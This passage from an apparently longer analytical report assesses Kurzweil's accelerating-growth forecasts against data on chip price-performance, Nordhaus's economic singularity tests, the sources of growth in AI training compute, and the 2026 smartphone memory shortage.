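Some defenders of Kurzweil's curve have run into this problem. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a LessWrong post, adds a 2023 graphics card to his chart and finds the trend "essentially unabated". The card, AMD's RX 7600, performs 21.4 trillion operations per second and cost $270, or about $8 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ for that year, about 135 times more. According to the formula, computers should have reached the card's price-performance in 2016.

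A 135-fold gap is easy to overlook on a chart that runs from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{16}$, because it takes up only a tenth of the height. Inflation since 2005 explains less than a factor of two. One commenter gives figures for another card that use very low-precision arithmetic and a technique for skipping part of the work. These figures reduce the gap to about 13-fold, but it isn't clear that such operations should count as full calculations.

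The growth rate is a bigger problem for the curve than the level. Another commenter, an AI researcher who used to design chips, worked out how long each hundredfold improvement in performance per dollar had taken. The table converts those figures into doubling times and compares them with Kurzweil's formula.

| Period of the hundredfold gain | Recorded doubling time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
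| 1997–2003 | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 2003–2012 | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 2012–2023 | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |

The doubling time was getting longer, although under Kurzweil's law it should have shortened. These figures are based on a few record-setting machines, and different choices would change them. But together with Grace's finding and the memory trends, they are fairly strong evidence that the acceleration had stopped by the early twenty-first century.

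The post's reply is that each type of hardware follows an S-curve, so a slowdown within the era of graphics processors is expected before the next type takes over. Prices could also fall without any improvement in chips, because buyers pay far more for AI processors than they cost to make, but cutting profit margins can lower prices only once. If every slowdown counts as a lull before the next type of hardware, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the law.

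Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. According to the post, computing will become about 1,000 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 if Kurzweil's curve holds, and about ten times cheaper if growth is merely exponential. The larger figure looks too high given the post's own doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. If that time shortens as slowly as in Kurzweil's formula, computing would become about 230 times cheaper by 2030. The curves differ even more over longer periods. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled steadily every 1.7 years, starting from the 2023 card, $1,000 would buy enough to match Kurzweil's estimate for one brain in about 2035 and his estimate for all of humanity in about 2090, instead of 2023 and 2049.

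### The complexity brake

Even if hardware had improved on Kurzweil's schedule, human-level AI would still have required the right software. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, notes that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 ran at $93 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. That is about nine times the speed Kurzweil thought necessary to reproduce the functions of a brain, but human-level AI did not follow.

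Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this objection to Kurzweil in 2011. According to AI Impacts, they argued that human-level software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, but they expected a "complexity brake" to slow it instead. In a passage quoted by The Dish, they point out that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding it gets harder as we learn more.

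Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. Kurzweil does address software in the book's appendix, where he writes that similar formulas apply to our knowledge of human intelligence, which he regards as a main source of the software of intelligence. But those formulas assume that each unit of computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge, which is the assumption Allen and Greaves dispute.

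We can put the brake into Kurzweil's equations by dividing the growth of knowledge by $W^{\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means that discoveries get harder more quickly:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 N\, W^{1-\beta}$$

With constant resources and any positive $\beta$, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If resources grow exponentially at rate $c_4$, growth settles to a steady exponential at rate $c_4/\beta$, rather than a double exponential. The same kind of equation fitted the transistor record, with $\beta$ at about 0.19. In hardware, at least, progress got harder as the technology improved, and the industry spent more to offset this.

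Allen and Greaves's argument is weaker where it ties AI to brain science. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from training large neural networks on data, without a detailed understanding of the brain, an approach much closer to building something from scratch. Their brake may slow that work too, but we can't infer how much from the difficulty of neuroscience.

### Why cheap computing need not speed up the economy

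Kurzweil also expected the economy to accelerate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* calls him the first public intellectual of his generation to argue that AI and information technology would radically increase economic activity. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, tested this idea. He circulated a draft of his paper in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in 2021.

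Nordhaus accepted that computing had improved very quickly, and estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. (This is probably a logarithmic rate, since a literal 53% fall every year would be far steeper than his chart shows.) But people also need goods that aren't electronic, such as food, and producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as computing. The effect of cheaper computing on the whole economy therefore depends on how easily it can replace those other inputs.

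Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how strongly producers shift towards an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, they shift so much that the input's share of total costs rises. The share falls if the elasticity is below 1 and stays the same if it is exactly 1.

The table models an economy with two inputs, information and labour, that start out equally important. Labour stays constant while the supply of information grows a million-fold. The production function is the standard one with a constant elasticity of substitution.

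| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in output | Information's final share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | almost 0% |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 50% |
| 2 | about 250,000-fold | 99.9% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the million-fold improvement only doubles output, and further improvement adds almost nothing because labour is the bottleneck. Labour is no longer a bottleneck at an elasticity of 2, because production can then rely almost entirely on information.

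Nordhaus's singularity comes from adding investment to the high-elasticity case. Once information capital (computers, software and the like) does nearly all the work, output is $Y = cAK$, where $K$ is the amount of capital, $A$ is its productivity and $c$ is a constant. Suppose people invest a fraction $s$ of output in more capital, and productivity improves at a constant rate $h$ from a starting value $A_0$. Capital then grows at the rate $sY/K = scA$, and output grows at the rate

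$$g_Y = h + scA_0e^{ht}$$

The growth rate has no upper limit. More output pays for more capital, and each new unit of capital is more productive than the last. Because this productivity grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential like Kurzweil's, with rising productivity in place of his growing resources. But Nordhaus gets this result only if information can readily replace everything else.

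In his simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but output grows so much that wages still rise faster and faster, and by year 80 they are growing 200% a year.

Even this runaway growth builds up slowly compared with a rapid takeoff. If productivity improves 10% a year, the accelerating part of the growth rate doubles about every seven years. It would double sooner if capital improved faster.

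Nordhaus also noted that if consumers spend a rising share of their money on the products that improve fastest, overall growth speeds up, though only towards the growth rate of those products. Data on 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 showed a slight tendency for products whose prices fell fastest to take a smaller share of spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1% a year. Information products were a partial exception, because their share of spending rose even as their prices fell.

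### The tests and their results

Nordhaus then listed the signs the American economy should show if it were approaching a singularity in production. He defined the singularity as the point where growth exceeds 20% a year, which is close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The table gives the tests from the 2017 draft.

| What an approaching singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found | Result | Implied date |
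|---|---|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, and the data can't show whether it is higher or lower | Ambiguous | None |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and only 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| A rising share of income for capital | A rise of almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
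| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative | None |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, mostly from software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative | None |

The date of 2100 comes from a straight-line projection. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was about 40% in 2015, so rising at 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take another 85 years to reach 80%. Nordhaus's summary table rounds this up to about 100 years. He calls such projections primitive and warns that nobody fully understands why capital's share has risen, and that housing and measurement errors may account for much of the rise.

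The last test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss a boom in productivity because they undercount the value of new devices and apps. Nordhaus reasoned that if unmeasured improvements in computers were making other industries much more productive, the gains should show up in the output of those industries, but he saw no sign of them.

The published version uses slightly different tests. According to the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, they include the price of capital, which should collapse near a singularity but was falling slowly outside computing, and wage growth, which should accelerate but was slowing. The article still concludes that the singularity is not near. Its introduction, which *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reposts, calls this conclusion tentative and presents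 the tests as a source of early warning.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that cheap computing had already started to accelerate the economy by 2015, but they are much less informative about whether it could. According to Nordhaus, that depends entirely on the elasticity of substitution, and the estimates can't distinguish a value slightly above 1, which eventually leads to runaway growth, from one slightly below 1, which leads to stagnation. He found an elasticity above 1 for information capital alone, though the elasticity for computers and other equipment may have fallen below 1 since 2000.

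### Could past data reveal a threshold?

All these tests use data from a period when machines could do some human work but not most of it. If the important change comes when AI can do nearly everything a worker does, the earlier data might show no sign of it. Nordhaus's example of aircraft pilots supports this objection. Going from two pilots to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but going from one to none means labour no longer limits the number of flights.

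The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Suppose production requires 100 tasks in fixed proportions, and workers do all of them at first. Each year machines take over one task at negligible cost, and the workers move to the tasks that remain. Output per worker grows 1% in the first year, and after 50 years it is still growing only about 2% a year. Growth first reaches 20% in year 95, five years before machines do all the tasks.

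An economist who applied Nordhaus's tests in year 50 of this example would have found productivity growth that was slow and rising too gradually to attract much attention. Capital's share of income would have been close to zero, and would have stayed there almost to the end, because the machines cost so little. The elasticity measured from past data would also have been misleading, because labour is a bottleneck only while some tasks still need people.

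Nordhaus's tests can give decades of warning if machines gradually replace labour as his model describes, but much less if the last few tasks matter most. The warning would be shorter still if a single general-purpose system learned many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. His data also stop in 2014 and 2015, before the current generation of AI.

Nordhaus makes a reasonable counterargument from the history of automation. As machines take over old tasks, people invent new ones, so the list of 100 tasks doesn't stay fixed. Businesses have also taken years or decades to learn to use technologies such as steam and electricity. But he accepts that this pattern would break down if superintelligent machines took over the work of automating tasks, because automation could then outpace the invention of new tasks.

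One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion treats the tests as evidence for a later singularity, but not as decisive. The participant argues that acceleration tends to be followed by more acceleration, and stagnation by more stagnation, so the slow growth of recent decades suggests a delay of at least 20 to 40 years. Based on economic arguments alone, the participant would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still sees a meaningful chance of one soon. This seems about right. Decades of slow productivity growth should lower our estimate of the chance of a sudden acceleration, because many of the ways it could happen would have left some trace by now.

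The threshold objection also applies to Kurzweil's argument. If data from before the threshold can't show how the economy will behave after it, then a chart of computing prices since 1890 can't show when AI will reach the threshold or how quickly it will advance beyond that point.

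## AI training compute: how much comes from better chips

AI developers have increased their use of computation much faster than its price has fallen. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, developers could train such models in 2030 with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, gives the same rate for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

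Several of the recent data points are educated guesses, because companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative, and its probable range spans a factor of four. Growth was also slower than expected in 2025. Epoch AI attributes this to developers prioritizing post-training, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as reasoning through a problem. Post-training had used a small part of the total compute, so developers could expand it greatly without making the whole training run much larger, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

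Training compute can grow because a dollar buys more computation or because developers spend more. Better chips can keep increasing the computation a dollar buys for as long as engineers find improvements, but developers can only increase spending until they run out of money.

### What a dollar spent on AI chips buys

Epoch AI estimates how much performance buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides by their total price:

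$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i P_i\, n_i}{\sum_i c_i\, n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ sold in the quarter, $P_i$ is the performance of one such chip and $c_i$ is its price in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that buyers spend more on count for more, so the result describes the average deal buyers got, not the best one available. An exponential fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

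Growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the series is so short, the estimated growth rate also depends on the fitting method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold increase, or about 40% a year. A longer comparison supports the higher estimate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so it gives 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also 49% a year over nine years.

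Growth was slower in older data. In 2022, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. For the processors that AI researchers used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 Nvidia datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025. Chip speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. But launch prices rose 14.8% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than speed.

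| Estimate | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations per second | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 32-bit operations per second | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations per second | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Operations per second, adjusted for number format | 49% | 1.7 years |
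| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Memory bandwidth | 8% | 9 years |

The two 32-bit estimates are nearly the same, although they cover different chips and periods. Much of the apparent speed-up in the later rows therefore comes from the choice of number format. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits, and AI training works well with numbers that have fewer bits. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and circuits for multiplying matrices in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

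Comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 4-bit speed would count the use of shorter numbers as hardware progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues make this objection to "Huang's law", a claim about graphics processors that implies nearly double the progress they find. Epoch AI avoids most of the problem by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. But Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its adjusted score is still over 50% higher with 4-bit numbers.

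Prices are just as hard to compare. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered almost six times as much compute per dollar as Nvidia's H100 in Epoch AI's data. Part of that lead exists because Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but prices Google's chips at only what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Rental prices are different again. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight, even though the chips on sale were better than ever.

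These estimates all use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which a chip reaches only if its memory can supply data fast enough. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth grew 32.5% a year, or about 17-fold in ten years. Programs that need a lot of data for each calculation therefore gained much less from the newer chips than the table suggests. Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

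About 1.5-fold a year is a reasonable round figure for improvement in recent AI chips, though perhaps a little high for the long run. The table doesn't show that improvement has sped up, since the interval around 49% easily includes the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic over 18 years.

### Dividing up the fivefold growth

If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the remaining factor is $5/1.49$, or about 3.4. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, better chips account for a quarter of the growth. The rest comes mostly from buying or renting more chips and using them for longer.

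The factor of 3.4 is rough, because the fivefold growth dates from 2020 and the chip figure only from 2023. Using the ends of the two confidence intervals gives a range of 2.4 to 4.4. Spending data also suggest that better chips account for the smaller part of the growth. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with chips and staff as the biggest expenses. They spread the price of the chips over the chips' working life and charge each run for its share. A 2.4-fold growth in costs and a 1.49-fold improvement in chips would make compute grow 3.6-fold a year, less than the fivefold growth since 2020. The difference may come from the different periods, or from developers making fuller use of their chips. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since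 2010, which averaged 4.4-fold a year, to increased spending.

In a more direct calculation, Epoch AI looked at the chips behind the largest training runs since 2018. Each year the chips were 1.41 times as fast as the year before, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. (These factors multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute, because some models lack data on one or more of them.) Faster chips again account for a little over a quarter of the growth. But faster chips also cost more, so some of that quarter came from higher spending.

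Longer runs contributed about a third of the growth, and they can't keep getting longer. While a run is in progress, chips and algorithms improve, so a developer that starts later may finish with a better model. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and the run uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts. If these improve at a continuous rate $g$, a run of length $D$ achieves an amount proportional to

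$$D\,e^{-gD}$$

which is largest when $D = 1/g$. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, $g$ is $\ln(1.49 \times 3)$, or about 1.5 per year, and the best length is eight months. Epoch AI, which uses a model of this kind that also includes growing budgets, warns that total compute could grow more slowly after 2027 as runs stop getting longer. Developers could make up for it only by using even more chips.

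### How fast algorithms improve

Developers have also learned to get more out of each operation. Researchers usually measure this by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to the same performance. The gains come from better training data as well as better algorithms, and estimates of their size vary widely.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
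| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and others, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Leading models on many benchmarks |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Matching existing capabilities, 2023–2025 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that threefold is the standard estimate. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

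For the sixfold estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score $C$ for each model. They assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the gain in capability from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same score with $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less compute. They found $k$ by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, and $e^{0.297/0.168}$ is about 6.

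Because $k$ is in the exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on the estimated gain. Using only Meta's Llama 2 models gives a yearly gain of 4-fold, while using only its Llama 3.1 models gives 20-fold. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold, and the low end would mean almost no progress. If Ho and colleagues instead use the models with the highest $b$ at each date, the central estimate rises to 9-fold.

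The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates how quickly the compute needed for an *existing* level of capability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. This "catch-up" progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Training on a larger model's output helps followers catch up, but it doesn't give the leader a better model than anyone has trained before.

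Trend lines fitted to a few models are also unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which naively implies a yearly gain of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold. More elaborate statistical models have other weaknesses. One such model assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, and correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. The Epoch AI essay estimates a gain of around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's analysis estimates 20-fold for the following year, with a range from twofold to 200-fold. Neither range rules out a threefold gain.

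Some of the measured gains may really come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older type they replaced. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. If that trend continues to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the transformer would be over 20,000 times as efficient. The paper attributes 72% of the gains at the scale of 2023, measured logarithmically, to the switch to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

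If this is right, a few old inventions became more valuable as training runs grew, and the annual gains are weaker evidence of how often researchers find new ones. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP and the result for large models is extrapolated over five powers of ten. The study also leaves out post-training and didn't test better data experimentally. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt calculations that treat compute and algorithms as independent, such as Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute. If budgets stopped growing, part of the algorithmic factor might shrink as well.

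### Old capabilities get cheaper, new ones cost more

Efficiency also affects the cost of running a model after training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it would have cost to run models through three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the amount of text each model read and wrote by the lowest price any provider charged. Price lists alone would be misleading, since a newer model may cost less per word but write many more words while it reasons.

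The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value, but only about half as much across all models. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

Competition and cheaper hardware explain some of this. To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so no company can charge much more than they cost to run. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found that the models themselves became about three times as efficient each year.

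*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate next to the 2024 result for pre-training and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three imply that the compute or cost for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cost of training a model differs from the cost of running it, and Amodei's figure is a guess.

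Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. At these rates, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 next year, while the best result then available would cost $3,000 to $18,000. On the science benchmark, about half of the progress coincided with higher spending per test. A curve of the best scores therefore overstates how quickly AI improves for someone with a fixed budget. But dismissing a new capability because it is expensive would be a mistake, since its price is likely to fall quickly.

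### How long spending can grow

Spending on AI data centres was heading towards $1 trillion a year in 2026. In its analysis of who uses the world's AI compute, Epoch AI puts that spending at almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the world's for a while as they take a larger share. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% after five years.

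After that, a leading developer's compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Suppose spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and compute has to keep quadrupling every year. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, spending must grow 2.7-fold a year, to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and about $19 trillion in 2030, which is close to a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. The trend in training compute is therefore poor evidence for a rapid takeoff beyond the next few years, because the trend can continue only if a takeoff is already under way.

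By 2026, there were signs that growth in AI computing power was becoming harder to sustain. The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings to keep expanding.

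Electricity is another constraint. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that kept tripling each year, OpenAI would need over 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. All the AI computing in the world drew only tens of gigawatts in 2026. More efficient chips help, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best Nvidia chips improved 55% a year in 16-bit operations per watt. Operations per dollar improved more slowly, so on these trends spending on chips grows faster than demand for power.

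Better chips have contributed less to the growth in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. Bandwidth per dollar improved only about 8% a year on Nvidia's chips, so almost all of the increase must have come from spending more.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Even if spending levelled off, developers' total computing power would keep growing, because they would add new chips to those they already have, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

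### What better chips would achieve alone

The capability scores from Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much each source of growth has contributed to better AI. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If a model's capability score $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as $C = k \ln F + b$, with $k = 0.168$, then multiplying compute by 1.49 adds $0.168 \times \ln 1.49$, or about 0.07 points.

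| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Points per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips for the same money | 1.49 | 0.07 | 12% |
| More spending and longer runs | 3.4 | 0.20 | 36% |
| Better algorithms and data | 6 | 0.30 | 52% |

The total of 0.57 is close to the measured 0.55, but this is weak evidence for the model, because $b$ is defined as whatever compute doesn't explain. The split between compute and algorithms is also uncertain, for the same reasons as the sixfold estimate. The small share for chips is more certain, because it stays between about 9% and 15% of the measured gain for any value of $k$ that Ho and colleagues found.

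If budgets, run lengths and algorithms stayed fixed, better chips would take about eight years to produce another gain as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Over ten years, they would increase the compute a fixed budget buys about 54-fold. At the recent rate of growth, the compute used in training runs increases that much in two and a half years. Hardware progress at this pace suggests a takeoff that lasts decades, unless superhuman AI needs only a few more doublings of compute than human-level AI. A faster takeoff would require budgets that keep multiplying or algorithms that improve without increasingly large training runs.

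## Smartphones and gaming graphics cards: what yearly product releases measure

Phones show what better chips can do when the budget barely grows. The standard iPhone is a convenient example because Apple has sold a new version almost every year. The table compares the cheapest iPhone 6s of 2015 with the cheapest iPhone 17 of 2025.

| | iPhone 6s, 2015 | iPhone 17, 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
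| Storage | 16 GB | 256 GB | 32% |
| Memory | 2 GB | 8 GB | 15% |
| US launch price | $649 | $799 | 2% |

Storage and memory multiplied and the processor became several times faster, while the price rose less than American consumer prices in general. Comparing two models can't show whether growth was steady in between, and some of it came in jumps that Apple chose. In 2025, for example, the company doubled the minimum storage to 256 gigabytes without raising the price.

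The cost of the largest AI training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the price of an iPhone would have risen from $649 to about $4 million in ten years, and the $4 million phone would surely do things that the $649 one couldn't. So anyone who infers from phones that AI will improve slowly is comparing a product with a nearly fixed budget to a technology whose budget has multiplied.

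### Why steady improvement is hard to notice

If phone processors get 20% faster every year, they will be about six times as fast after ten years, but phone owners may notice little of this improvement.

The processor causes only part of the wait. If a web page takes two seconds to open, half a second because of the processor and the rest because of the network, a processor twice as fast cuts the wait to 1.75 seconds. A processor six times as fast cuts it to about 1.6 seconds, and no processor could bring it below 1.5. Many other tasks, such as opening a message, already finish so quickly that people can't perceive a further gain. A benchmark still records the full improvement because it measures only how long the processor takes.

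Heat and battery life also limit the speed that a phone can sustain. That speed is roughly

$$\text{operations per second} = \text{power in watts} \times \text{operations per joule}$$

A phone has no fan and has to run all day on a small battery, so the power it uses hardly grows from one model to the next. Its sustained speed can grow only as fast as the chip's efficiency, and shrinking transistors has saved less power since Dennard scaling ended. A short benchmark may record a speed that the phone can't hold for more than a few minutes. Data centres don't have a fixed power limit like a phone's.

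Manufacturers also design phones for particular price ranges. They can use a better chip to make a better phone for the same price or an equally good phone for less. Someone who always buys at one price sees only the better phones, but the lower prices brought phones to people who could not have afforded them before. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones that cost less than $100 in 2025, according to the market-research firm IDC.

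Finally, the release schedule divides progress into small steps. If processors improve 20% a year, someone who buys every new phone gets a 20% faster one each time, while someone who waits four years gets one about twice as fast. If manufacturers released a new model every six months, each would be less than 10% faster than the last. The rate of improvement would be the same in all three cases. Comparing a new chatbot with this year's phone is misleading for the same reason, because the size of the step depends on how long the developer waited between releases.

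The release schedule is a business decision and can change for reasons unrelated to the technology. Apple decided to move the launch of its next standard iPhone from late 2026 to early 2027. The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026* (2025) reports IDC's estimate that the move would reduce iPhone shipments by 4.2% in 2026. A chart of standard iPhones by calendar year would show no progress in 2026, even if Apple's engineers had worked at their usual pace.

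### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 phones became dearer and scarcer, largely because of the boom in AI. Shipments had grown for ten quarters in a row before they fell 4.1% in the first quarter, as Popal, Scarsella and colleagues (2026), in *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline*, report. They fell 7.4% in the second quarter. In the third they fell 22% to 255.3 million, a record drop according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). (All of these compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.)

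Phones and AI servers both use DRAM, as well as NAND flash chips for storage. An AI server needs far more memory than a phone or a laptop, and its buyers pay more for it. According to IDC (2025), the major memory manufacturers responded by moving capacity to products for AI data centres, such as the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to an AI chip, instead of expanding production of the ordinary memory that consumer devices use. Phone makers could not always get enough memory just by paying more. In *Smartphone market to shrink 13% due to memory chip crisis, says IDC* (Savov, 2026), Cristiano Amon, the head of the phone-chip supplier Qualcomm, says that the amount of memory available would determine the size of the phone market.

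IDC revised its forecasts repeatedly as the shortage got worse.

| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | $465 | |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +2% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | −2.9% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | $586 | −12.6% |

In November 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario was a fall of only 5.2%, according to Kundu (2026), in *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch*. Three months later its central forecast was a 13% fall, though Popal and Jeronimo (2026), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, still expected a small recovery in 2027. By May, IDC (2026) had added the war between the United States and Iran as a further source of rising costs and no longer expected a recovery in 2027. The August forecast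 of a 16.7% fall, by Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, was the most pessimistic for 2026.

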